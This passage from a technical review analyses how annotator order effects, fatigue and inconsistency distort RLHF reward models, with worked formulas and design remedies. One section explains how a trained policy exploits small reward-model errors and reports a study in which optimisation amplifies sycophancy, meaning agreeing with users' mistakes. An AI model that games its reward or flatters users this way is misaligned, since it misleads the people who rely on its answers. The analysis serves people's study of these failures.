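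The researchers searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that one person gave to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and in the others the participant may have liked one answer more. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold and about 44,000 pairs, 55% differed by at least 15 points.

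To be stricter, the researchers kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
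| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The 57% in the first row does not measure how often annotators lack a preference, because every pair in the table already had a gap of at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the pairs partly by judging from the content whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference, so it is not surprising that all 18 pairs involving greetings and other pleasantries ended up in the first row. One person who rates the same answer three times can also supply several of the 44 pairs.

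PRISM-X provides a figure without this selection. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations at the end of each round, and Kirk and colleagues compared the two results across 1,855 rounds. The same model came first in both 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The average Kendall's τ was 0.57, which means the rating and the ranking disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in five. Participants evidently do have preferences, but they reversed quite a few of them within minutes.

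Cleaning a dataset can make judgements look more stable than they are. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each task and removed tasks where even those three were far apart. Such cleaning may well remove mistakes, but it would raise agreement even if every label were random.

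### Wording, strictness and the 18.6%

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases in which one annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these cases (36%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

That figure overstates the problem because four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a scene of animal abuse was. About 106 of the differences on these pairs went in the direction the researchers expected. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Three pairs are a small sample, and the rate varied from 5%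 for a question about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor request.

Their best-known result is that excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did.

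The low-ratio annotators may not have been better judges. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm between 95 and 100 gets a low ratio, while someone who gives 30 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for instructions gets a high one. The measure may favor strict annotators as well as consistent ones, and excluding people with high ratios would then make more prompts count as harmful, whether or not the excluded ratings were mistaken.

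The majority verdicts on borderline prompts could also easily change from one draw to the next, because the researchers drew five annotators at a time for each prompt. In an appendix, they report 17 reversals when they used only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they used only the less consistent half, but they don't give the number of prompts. Counting the reversals with a random half of the annotators would show how much of the effect comes from consistency.

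Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that errors average out when enough people judge each item. They answer that the errors skew in one direction, since less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, but that answer depends on the questionable measure above. They also consider whether a more flexible statistical model could handle the noise, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability, and object that different problems need different remedies. A developer should probably discard ratings of "Hi there!" but rewrite the instructions if annotators disagree about what a neutral political answer is for. This is a good point, but acting on it requires a dependable way to tell the cases apart, and the table of 44 pairs shows how much interpretation that takes.

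Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. But someone can pass a check and still skim the next answer, so inattention probably explains more than the four pairs they attribute to it. They answer the objection that testing for consistency costs too much by saying that repeating a small share of items would be enough to start with. They also expect human judgement to remain important for safety and personalisation even as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF data, or whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

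### Explanations the data cannot separate

Even 1.8 million votes cannot show why people judge related models more decisively. In Thurstone's account, a momentary influence, such as wanting a funny answer, affects a voter's impression of both models, but lasting differences between voters can produce the same pattern.

Suppose models A and B share a chatty style that half of voters like and half dislike, while C is plain. The style adds 2 to A's and B's log-odds of beating C among voters who like it, and subtracts 2 among the rest. Apart from style, A is better than both B and C by 1 on the same scale. A beats B 73% of the time because their styles cancel out. A beats C in 95% of votes from people who like chattiness and 27% from people who don't, for an average of 61%. B and C split their votes evenly, but in the pooled votes A has a larger lead over B, which shares its style, than over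 C. This happens without any voter's taste changing.

Telling these accounts apart would require several votes from the same people on similar prompts. A voter who dislikes chattiness should keep choosing C over A, while a voter whose wishes change from moment to moment should not. A developer could train a model to suit each group in the first case but would gain little from doing so in the second.

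The unstable ratings in PRISM are similarly ambiguous. Participants rated each opening answer beside up to three others, from models the software chose at random. The same greeting could look poor next to a warm, detailed reply and excellent next to an error message. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the other answers on the screen or the earlier conversation. Some of the 25 cases they attribute to having no preference could therefore be context dependence, in which a person has a stable view of which greeting is better but no fixed idea of what deserves a 50.

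## What the errors do to a reward model

A reward model works only from the text of the prompt and the output, so it has no information about where the output appeared on the screen, how tired the annotator was or what else she had read. If any of these influenced her choice, the influence ends up in the score, either as noise or as credit for something in the text. Correlation between comparisons from the same ranking mostly makes scores noisier, or causes overfitting as it did at OpenAI. Order effects can also change the values that the scores converge on.

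### Position effects in random order

Suppose the first output on the screen gets an advantage of $b$ in log-odds. The probability that A beats B is then

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B + b)\ \text{ if A comes first,}\qquad \sigma(r_A - r_B - b)\ \text{ if B comes first.}$$

*DIAL* (2026), which uses this formula to correct language models that act as judges, traces it to a 1977 model by Davidson and Beaver.

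If the true gap is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, A wins 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second. In random order its average win rate is 72.0%, compared with 73.1% if position had no effect. A reward model fitted without $b$ therefore estimates a gap of ln(0.720/0.280) ≈ 0.94.

Position changes the winner in about 10% of comparisons between A and B, but it lowers A's average win rate only slightly, because A gains almost as many wins by coming first as it loses by coming second. Reversing 2.4% of the labels at random would lower the average by the same amount.

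Randomizing the order also preserves the ranking of the scores if $b$ is the same for every pair. The better output still wins more than half the time, and a larger gap still means more wins, so only the scale shrinks. With $b$ at 0.13, about the size of the tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference, a gap of 1 becomes 0.996. Only a very large bias shrinks the scale much. With $b$ at 2, the same gap becomes 0.45.

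The scale matters more when a developer pools several judges and estimates how sensitive each one is to quality. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a language model judge that chose the first output in more than 99% of judgements when it was shown the same pairs in both orders. A fit that ignored position ranked this judge 17th out of 18 for sensitivity, although a strong position bias can hide a judge's sensitivity. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, adding position to the fit replaced claude-v1 with GPT-4 at the top of the ranking, in agreement with human votes.

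### When one model always comes second

Suppose the software always shows model X's outputs second, and $b$ is still 0.5 in favour of the first output. If X and its rival are equally good, X wins only 38% of the time. The fitted gap is −0.5 instead of 0, and collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty in that estimate without correcting it.

The reward model's input doesn't identify which model wrote an output, so training attributes the penalty to whatever features mark X's style. If X uses more headings than its rival, the reward model may assign the whole penalty of 0.5 to headings. It would then give lower scores to a different model that uses headings, even though no annotator disliked them. If X comes second only 70% of the time, the effect is smaller, with a fitted gap of about −0.2.

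*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI's performance on job tasks, collected some of its ratings without randomising the order of the outputs. The researchers later adjusted those ratings using position effects estimated partly from a wave of ratings in which the order was randomised.

### Tired annotators and conspicuous features

Fatigue does little harm to the ranking of scores if it only makes choices more random. Suppose half the comparisons come from tired annotators, for whom a gap in quality counts half as much. A true gap of 1 then produces an average win rate of 67.7% and a fitted gap of 0.74.

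The errors are worse if tired annotators also switch to an easier criterion, such as length. Suppose a concise answer is better than a padded one by 0.4, so that fresh annotators choose it 60% of the time. Tired annotators halve that gap and give the longer answer a bonus of 1, so they choose the concise answer only 31% of the time. If half the comparisons come from tired annotators, the padded answer wins 55% overall and the reward model scores it higher. The order reverses whenever tired annotators make more than about a third of the comparisons.

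*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that changes in annotators' states act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. It also argues that if some states are common and push judgements in the same direction, averaging cannot remove their effect, even when annotators work independently. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data on annotators.

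There is little evidence that tired annotators switch to judging by length or formatting. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, which may mean that they were paying less attention. But runs also get longer if later batches contain more texts with the same sentiment. And an inattentive annotator who keeps clicking the left-hand output adds only noise if the software randomises positions. The Dutch rail travellers described earlier made much noisier choices as they went on, but their priorities hardly changed.

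Anchoring has a less obvious effect. In the earlier model of contrast within a pair, where $c$ is the strength of the contrast, the lead an annotator sees for A, averaged over both orders, is

$$\left(1+\frac{c}{2}\right)(s_A - s_B).$$

With $c$ at 0.3, contrast exaggerates the lead by 15%. If it applies equally to everything she notices, only the scale changes. But if she contrasts the outputs mainly on what she sees at a glance, formatting gains up to 15% in weight while accuracy gains nothing.

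### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. With $n$ outputs, the Borda count of A is its average probability of winning,

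$$\mathrm{BC}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} P(A \succ j),$$

where each output counts as beating itself half the time.

At the best fit, the scores predict each output's actual win rate, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. An output's predicted win rate rises with its score, so an output that won more often must have a higher score. This reasoning depends only on average win rates, so it holds whether the hidden context is the annotator's identity, her tiredness or the position of the outputs.

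Position can change the ranking even when the order is randomized, if it hurts some outputs more than others. Suppose annotators read the first output in full and skim the second. Output A saves its best material for the end, while B and C each seem as good skimmed as read in full. To keep the numbers simple, assume annotators always choose the output that seems better.

| Output | Value when first | Value when second | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
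|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 50% | 0.76 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 1.51 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 0 |

Of three outputs, A beats both B and C when it comes first and loses to both when it comes second, while B always beats C. Anyone who read all three in full would choose A, which also has the highest average value across positions. The reward model still ranks B first because the Borda count depends on how often an output wins, not by how much.

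Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the scores rank outputs by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output, and the noise is reasonably well behaved. But they proved that, in general, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. For example, the votes in the table could equally have come from annotators who read everything in full, half of whom disliked A.

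The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a score that can take any value for each output. In practice, most outputs appear only a few times in a reward model's training data, and the model has to generalise from their features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which restates the Borda result, cites a further objection by Dai and Fleisig that, unlike an election with its fixed list of candidates, a language model can write a vast range of outputs and changes while the data are being collected.

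Pooling comparisons from different contexts can also produce a compromise that nobody prefers. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. A language model trained on a mixture of their choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models representing either taste. When the choices came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. If annotators prefer long answers in the morning and short ones when they are tired, a reward model could likewise favour a length that they never prefer.

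### When the choice sets change

A score $r(x, y)$ depends only on a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, not on the other outputs in the choice set. If those outputs affect preferences, the score reflects an average over the sets that annotators happened to see.

In the earlier example of the attraction effect, annotators split evenly between A and B until a slightly worse version of B was added, after which B led by 55% to 43%. If half the choice sets contain the worse version, a reward model fitted to the votes scores B about 0.12 higher than A. Suppose the policy (the language model in training) then improves and stops producing that version. Annotators would again split evenly between A and B, but the reward model would still score B higher until someone collected new data.

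Best-of-K choices are more exposed to these errors because near-identical outputs split the vote. Xu and colleagues showed that the popular type of output can lose its lead because the policy produces more of it.

Scores can shift even if no annotator is influenced by context. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. With only B and R in the data, B wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Once G is included, R wins 70% of its comparisons and B still wins 60%, so R gets the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of this kind of reversal, in which the trained policy almost never chose R when the data had two options but chose it nearly every time when the data had three.

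### Training on the best and the worst

Some developers train only on the outputs ranked best and worst in each set, since these are usually far apart and should give clean labels. But this also selects for annotator error, because the top output tends to be overestimated as well as good, and the bottom one underestimated as well as bad.

Suppose an annotator's impression of each output is its true quality plus an error, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. The average error in the top output is

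$$\frac{e_K}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. This comes to 0.40 for the winner of a pair and 1.05 for the best of nine. The worst output has an equally large error in the other direction.

The gap in true quality grows at the same rate, so half of the apparent lead is real in both cases. The share of wrong labels falls from 25% for random pairs to roughly 3% for pairs made from the best and worst of nine. Errors that favour a visible feature are the problem. If responses with an irrelevant feature win 55% of random pairs, they win about 63% of pairs made from the best and worst of nine. Choosing the best and worst increases the feature's advantage along with that of real quality, and the reward model cannot separate the two.

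Gross mistakes are more damaging. When the annotator in the earlier example puts the best of nine stories last, 22% of the labels from the full ranking are wrong. If the developer keeps only the best-against-worst pair, that pair always includes the misplaced story, so its label is always wrong.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines selection by a judge that makes no errors. Even then, pairs of the best and worst output have no exact Bradley–Terry form. The better output always wins, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the training loss. Larger sets of outputs make the differences easier to learn, but they concentrate the data on the extremes and leave fewer comparisons between middling outputs.

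Which of these matters more depends on how many pairs can be labeled. Using another reward model as the judge, the researchers found that 2,048 pairs drawn from sets of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, ordinary pairs beat pairs drawn from sets of eight by up to 10 percentage points. Selection can therefore help when labels are scarce, at least if the judge is reliable.

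When the judge is imperfect, picking training pairs from very large sets of outputs seems to backfire. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues used a reward model to score between 5 and 200 outputs per prompt, then trained policies directly on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Scoring more outputs did not steadily improve the policies and often made them worse. With 200 outputs, they got better results by using an output about two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected example, instead of the lowest-scoring one. For one Llama 3 model, combining this with a similar choice of preferred output raised the win rate by about 3 points, to 48.2%.

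This result is consistent with the extremes containing the largest scoring errors, but the experiment does not establish that explanation. The highest and lowest outputs also gave the lowest training loss, which the researchers think may indicate overfitting. The worst of 200 outputs may be so bad that there is little to learn from rejecting it.

### How a policy exploits a small error

If the position effect only adds noise, a policy cannot exploit it, because the policy does not control where its responses appear on an annotator's screen. But if the reward model has wrongly attributed the effect to headings, the policy can raise its reward by using more of them.

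Training usually rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. Under ideal conditions the result is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose half of the original model's outputs have headings, and headings add an undeserved 0.5 to the score but are otherwise unrelated to it. Training multiplies the odds of headings by $e^{0.5\lambda}$. Their share rises to 62% when $\lambda$ is 1, 88% when it is 4 and 99% when it is 10. A modest error in the score can therefore become a near-universal habit.

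Choosing the highest-scoring of N outputs has a similar effect. If the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, headings appear in about 62% of the chosen outputs when N is 4 and 77% when N is 64.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version for both methods in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring outputs, and the very highest scores count for more as optimisation gets stronger. The change also depends on how much the feature varies across the original model's outputs. If the model almost never uses headings, training has little to amplify at first.

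They tested the prediction on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common, while on the others it made correction more common. This experiment looked at a bias towards agreement, but the mathematics applies to any feature that an order effect has favoured.

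### What experiments have tested

The evidence linking order effects in human judgements to errors in a reward model still comes mainly from derivation and simulation. The most relevant experiments changed something about the annotators' task other than the order.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting human judgements to improve a reward model. The model's benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two outputs, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and leading language models. The three sets of prompts had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check, so the 0.4-point gain means little. The 3.2-point gain suggests that annotators' working conditions affect the reward model, but it doesn't show an effect of order.

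*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the interface or annotators' training could shift people's stated preferences while the underlying goal stayed fixed. Participants compared sequences of actions instead of texts.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels at random in a set of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The average gap between winners' and losers' scores halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Under Bradley–Terry, a true gap of 1 would halve at about 23%. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed its choice on 11% of test pairs.

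The effect on the model depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed 30% of labels, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs if the reversals were all on the closest pairs, compared with 23% if they were on the clearest ones. Order effects also change labels most often on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, which teaches the model the opposite of the right answer, whereas a position effect pushes about as many labels one way as the other when the order is random.

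### The case that the effects are too small to matter

A developer could reasonably argue that human order effects are small and that reward models tolerate noise. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators showed no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o tended to favour later outputs. Even a position effect of 0.5, far larger than the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, is equivalent to randomly reversing only 2% or 3% of labels.

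Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and concluded that reward models keep performing well until 30–40% of labels are wrong. The reversed labels moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, but the models usually still scored the right output higher.

With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages somewhat overstate how robust the models were, because guessing already gets half the answers right. A model with a best accuracy of 65% would fall to about 51% if it kept only 79% of that accuracy. Still, 30% is more than ten times the noise that a position effect of 0.5 would add. If the order is random and position affects all outputs alike, there is a strong case for ignoring the position effect.

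The case is much weaker for errors that follow a feature of the text. Random order does not stop tired annotators from favouring long answers, and it does not bring back a choice set that the policy no longer produces. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models can turn modest correlations in their training data into a much heavier reliance on superficial features.

Even random noise may push a reward model toward favoring longer outputs. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an output's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. A plausible explanation is that noise obscures subtle signs of quality more than it obscures length, which is easy to learn. Position might add 2% or 3% of noise, so its effect would presumably be slight.

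Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned its annotators' biases. If the same tired annotators label the test set, a model that has learned to favour long answers will score higher because it predicts their choices. A shared bias does not always inflate accuracy, since Kern and colleagues' tweet classifiers did no better on test labels collected with the same version of the task as their training labels. But a developer who tests only on labels that share the bias cannot tell whether it has inflated the score.

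## Designs and estimators that reduce the errors

Developers can reduce these errors when they collect judgements or when they fit the reward model. Collection is the sensible place to start, because most of the later corrections need records that only a well-designed task produces.

### Random order

The easiest remedy for position effects is to randomise the order of the outputs separately for each annotator and prompt, so that position does not favour any model or writing style on average. The order of the prompts should also be random, so that the same prompts do not always come at the end of a session, when annotators may be tired. The software should save both orders and the time of each judgement. This takes almost no extra work, and researchers cannot measure the effects later without these records.

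A simple check for order effects is to report how often each position wins. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), language models ranked five responses at a time. Across 15,000 rankings, each position took first place between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The researchers then randomised the order for every call.

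Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, ran two experiments in which about 5,000 people mostly judged invented political candidates. Position had no significant effect when people chose between two candidates. When they dragged six candidates into order, the one that started at the bottom of the list finished on average 0.70 places lower than the one that started at the top, perhaps because some people left the list much as they found it. The starting order was random, so adjusting for position barely changed the estimates of what people valued in a candidate. An interface that starts with an unsorted pool might avoid this position effect, though the researchers did not test one.

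Randomizing the order does not remove fatigue or the influence of the other options shown. Robinson and colleagues had some protection against context effects because they generated every candidate at random. The other candidates on the screen had no systematic connection with any one attribute, so context could bias the results only by changing how much weight people gave to an attribute. Comparisons of AI outputs have less of this protection because the outputs in a choice set often come from one model and share its style. Drawing the other outputs at random from several models would help, but the scores would still be averages over that particular mixture of models.

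### Showing every order equally often

Counterbalancing gives each output every position equally often by design instead of leaving this to chance. With two outputs, half the annotators see A first and half see B first. With four outputs, four annotators could see these orders:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each output appears once in each position and immediately follows each of the others once. This also spreads out contrast effects, because no output always follows the best one. Sports leagues have a similar problem. The thesis *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews tournament schedules that balance home and away games and equalise "carryover effects".

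This design needs four annotators per prompt, but many preference datasets have only one. A developer with one annotator per prompt can still balance the order across prompts, so that each model's outputs appear equally often in every position.

Language models can judge every pair in both orders, and the two results are worth keeping separate, not just averaging. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined whether models favour their own writing. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions less often than other models' descriptions, by 19.5 percentage points. But position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and only 26% of the others, which pulled the rate at which it chose its own descriptions towards 50%. Among comparisons where it chose the same text in both orders, it chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than other models'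 descriptions.

Removing a position effect does not always make judgements more accurate. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order of the scores in a marking guide detectably improved language models' agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests. The models in those eight tests had the strongest position effects. The other four tests were inconclusive.

### Repeating some comparisons

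Repeated comparisons measure how noisy an annotator is. Clayton and colleagues found that people who faced the same choice twice, moments apart, picked the same option only about 75% of the time. They model this as a swapping error, in which a person has a preference but reports the opposite with probability τ. If errors on the two occasions are independent, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

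$$(1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2.$$

If annotators give the same answer to a repeated comparison 75% of the time, the probability τ that an annotator chooses the output they don't prefer is about 0.15. If 60% of annotators choose A, the share who prefer it is (0.60 − τ)/(1 − 2τ), or about 64%. According to Clayton and colleagues, a new survey needs only one extra question to estimate τ.

Repeating comparisons in the original order also provides a control for swap tests on human annotators. If annotators repeat their choice 75% of the time in the original order and 70% after a swap, position probably explains the difference. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 1,250 repeats in the original order and 1,250 with the order swapped.

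Annotators may remember their earlier choices, the problem that deterred Gao and colleagues, so repeats should be far apart, with other prompts in between. A longer gap gives annotators' standards more time to change, but this should affect both groups of repeats about equally.

### Allowing ties

A "no preference" option addresses a different problem, that annotators who have no preference may pick an output because of its position. The developer should keep the ties, and can do so with Rao and Kupper's model, in which $t$ is the threshold:

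$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - t), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - t).$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If equally good outputs tie a quarter of the time, $t$ is about 0.51. When the true gap between two scores is 1, fitting $t$ along with the scores recovers that gap, while dropping the ties gives an estimate of 1.23.

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models for finer scales, with weak, moderate and strong preferences on either side of "no preference". These models can also allow for dependence between judgements by the same person. The main risk of offering ties is that annotators may use them to avoid difficult decisions. Estimating a tie threshold that varies between annotators would also require more data.

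### How many outputs to rank

As calculated earlier, a ranking of four equally good outputs is worth about 3.6 independent pairs, and a ranking of nine about 10.8. Judging those pairs separately would take 7.2 readings instead of 4, or 21.6 instead of 9. In general, separate pairs need

$$\frac{3(K-1)}{K+1}$$

times as many readings as a ranking, which is always less than three.

The saving shrinks if annotators become less reliable further down the list. In the table, the first choice is as reliable as a separate comparison, but the scale factor falls by a fixed percentage with each place. The table shows how many readings it would take to match a ranking using separate pairs, if the developer splits the ranking into pairs and weights them equally.

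| Fall in scale factor per place | To match a ranking of four (4 readings) | To match a ranking of nine (9 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 6.2 |

If the factor falls by 20% with each place, ranking nine outputs saves almost no reading, while ranking four still saves about a quarter. The factor for eighth place would then be 0.21, close to the 0.19 to 0.24 found in the Stockholm bus rankings. Some of the decline in the Stockholm data probably came from assuming the wrong noise distribution, so 20% may be too pessimistic.

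The experiments by Robinson and colleagues give a more direct estimate. People took an average of 214 seconds to complete four rounds with two candidates each, 425 seconds with four and 622 seconds with six. Time therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of candidates, although people also rated each candidate, which may explain part of this. Standard errors were 42% smaller with four candidates than with two, and 55% smaller with six. A ranking of four was therefore as informative as about 3.0 pairwise choices, and a ranking of six as informative as 4.9, compared with 3.6 and 6.4 in theory. For the same precision, ranking four took about a third less time than choosing between two, and ranking six about 42% less.

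The researchers also showed people two of the candidates again. People reversed 13% of their direct choices, but 22% of the preferences implied by rankings of four or six. In another test that added a new third candidate, they reversed 19% of preferences if they had originally chosen between two, 22% if they had ranked four and 25% if they had ranked six. Among people who had ranked candidates, adding a third caused few reversals beyond those expected from ordinary noise.

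The lower ranks still contained useful information. A model trained on one random pair from each ranking of six predicted people's later votes better than a model trained on the top two candidates, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the bottom ranks were reliable, because random pairs include easy contests such as best against worst, while the top two candidates are usually close. Robinson and colleagues recommend ranking four in most cases. Four also seems a sensible default for AI outputs, which take much longer to read than a short table about a candidate.

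A developer who needs to compare more outputs can use an *incomplete block design*, in which each annotator sees only some of them but every pair appears together equally often. For example, if the developer arranges nine outputs in a three-by-three grid, the rows, columns and diagonals (including diagonals that wrap around the edges) make 12 sets of three, and each pair appears in exactly one set.

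Twelve annotators who each rank three outputs do 36 readings, the same as four annotators who each rank all nine. If reliability is the same at every place in the ranking, the long rankings are equivalent to 43 independent pairs and the short ones to 27. If the scale factor falls 20% with each place, the long rankings are equivalent to 18 pairs and the short ones to 24. A misread output also reverses at most two labels in a short ranking, compared with eight in a long one. However, the short rankings require 12 people to read the prompt instead of four, which matters if the prompt includes a long document.

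The case for shorter sessions is weaker because there is little evidence on when annotators tire. Robinson and colleagues found no sign of fatigue over four to six rounds, but an annotator may work for hours. A developer could randomly assign annotators to different session lengths and compare how consistently they answer repeated pairs near the end of a session. Shorter sessions may require more annotators, each of whom has to learn the instructions.

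### Comparing answers to different prompts

Outputs that one model writes for the same prompt may be so similar that position or chance decides many of the comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. They generated two answers per prompt with six language models, and used an existing reward model to label 40,000 pairs with some random error. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts selected good answers better than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

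To find out why, they generated ten answers to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. When they paired the best answer with the worst, cross-prompt pairs helped less but did no obvious harm. Two randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were about as close in quality as the two middle-ranked ones, which suggests that the problem is common.

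It is unclear whether comparing answers to different prompts would work with human annotators. The labelling model already scored every answer on one scale, but a person may have no good way to decide whether a recipe is better than a proof. Annotators might also favour answers to easy prompts, which would not help the reward model choose between two answers to the same prompt, its main use during training. They would also have to read two prompts for each comparison. Deliberately generating more varied answers to one prompt, as Meta did for Community Alignment, avoids these problems.

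### Estimating the position effect

If the software recorded each output's position, a developer can add an order term, $b$, to the Bradley–Terry model, using Davidson and Beaver's formula from the previous section. The developer estimates $b$ along with the scores during training, then leaves it out when using the reward model. Estimating $b$ removes the slight shrinkage that remains after randomising. Existing software, including the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can do this for ordinary Bradley–Terry models.

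The order term works best when presentation order is randomised. If one model's output is always shown second, no amount of data can separate the position effect from a real difference in quality.

*DIAL* gives the exact condition for separating the position effect from the outputs' scores when each output has its own score. The comparisons must link all the outputs, and at least one closed loop of comparisons must have a nonzero total. A loop runs from one output through a series of comparisons back to the same output. Its total goes up by 1 whenever the output being left was shown first and down by 1 whenever it was shown second. The shortest loop with a nonzero total is a pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2 or −2.

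Comparing three outputs with each other once each also allows the position effect $b$ to be estimated, because $b$ enters each comparison with a plus or minus sign and three such terms cannot cancel out. This assumes that, without position effects, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to those of A over C. Correlated utilities and uneven attention both violate this assumption, and the estimate of $b$ could include the resulting error. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this risk. Training data for reward models usually include each text in only one choice set, so the models have to estimate $b$ across many different texts. Random order makes this possible by ensuring that a text's features do not predict its position.

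Averaging the results from both orders is simpler, but a strong position effect distorts the averages. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and $b$ is 2. The averaged win rates imply gaps of 0.45 between A and B, 0.45 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three gaps, because the first two add up to only 0.90. When $b$ is 0.5, the mismatch is just 0.02, so averaging is probably good enough for most human data.

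*DIAL* tested the order term on judgements by language models, using human votes to check the resulting scores. When 95% of the pairs appeared in only one order, a simple fit that ignored position became much worse at predicting the human votes, while fits with an order term remained stable. They also stayed stable after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. These judges had far stronger position effects than most annotators seem to have, so the gain for human data would probably be smaller.

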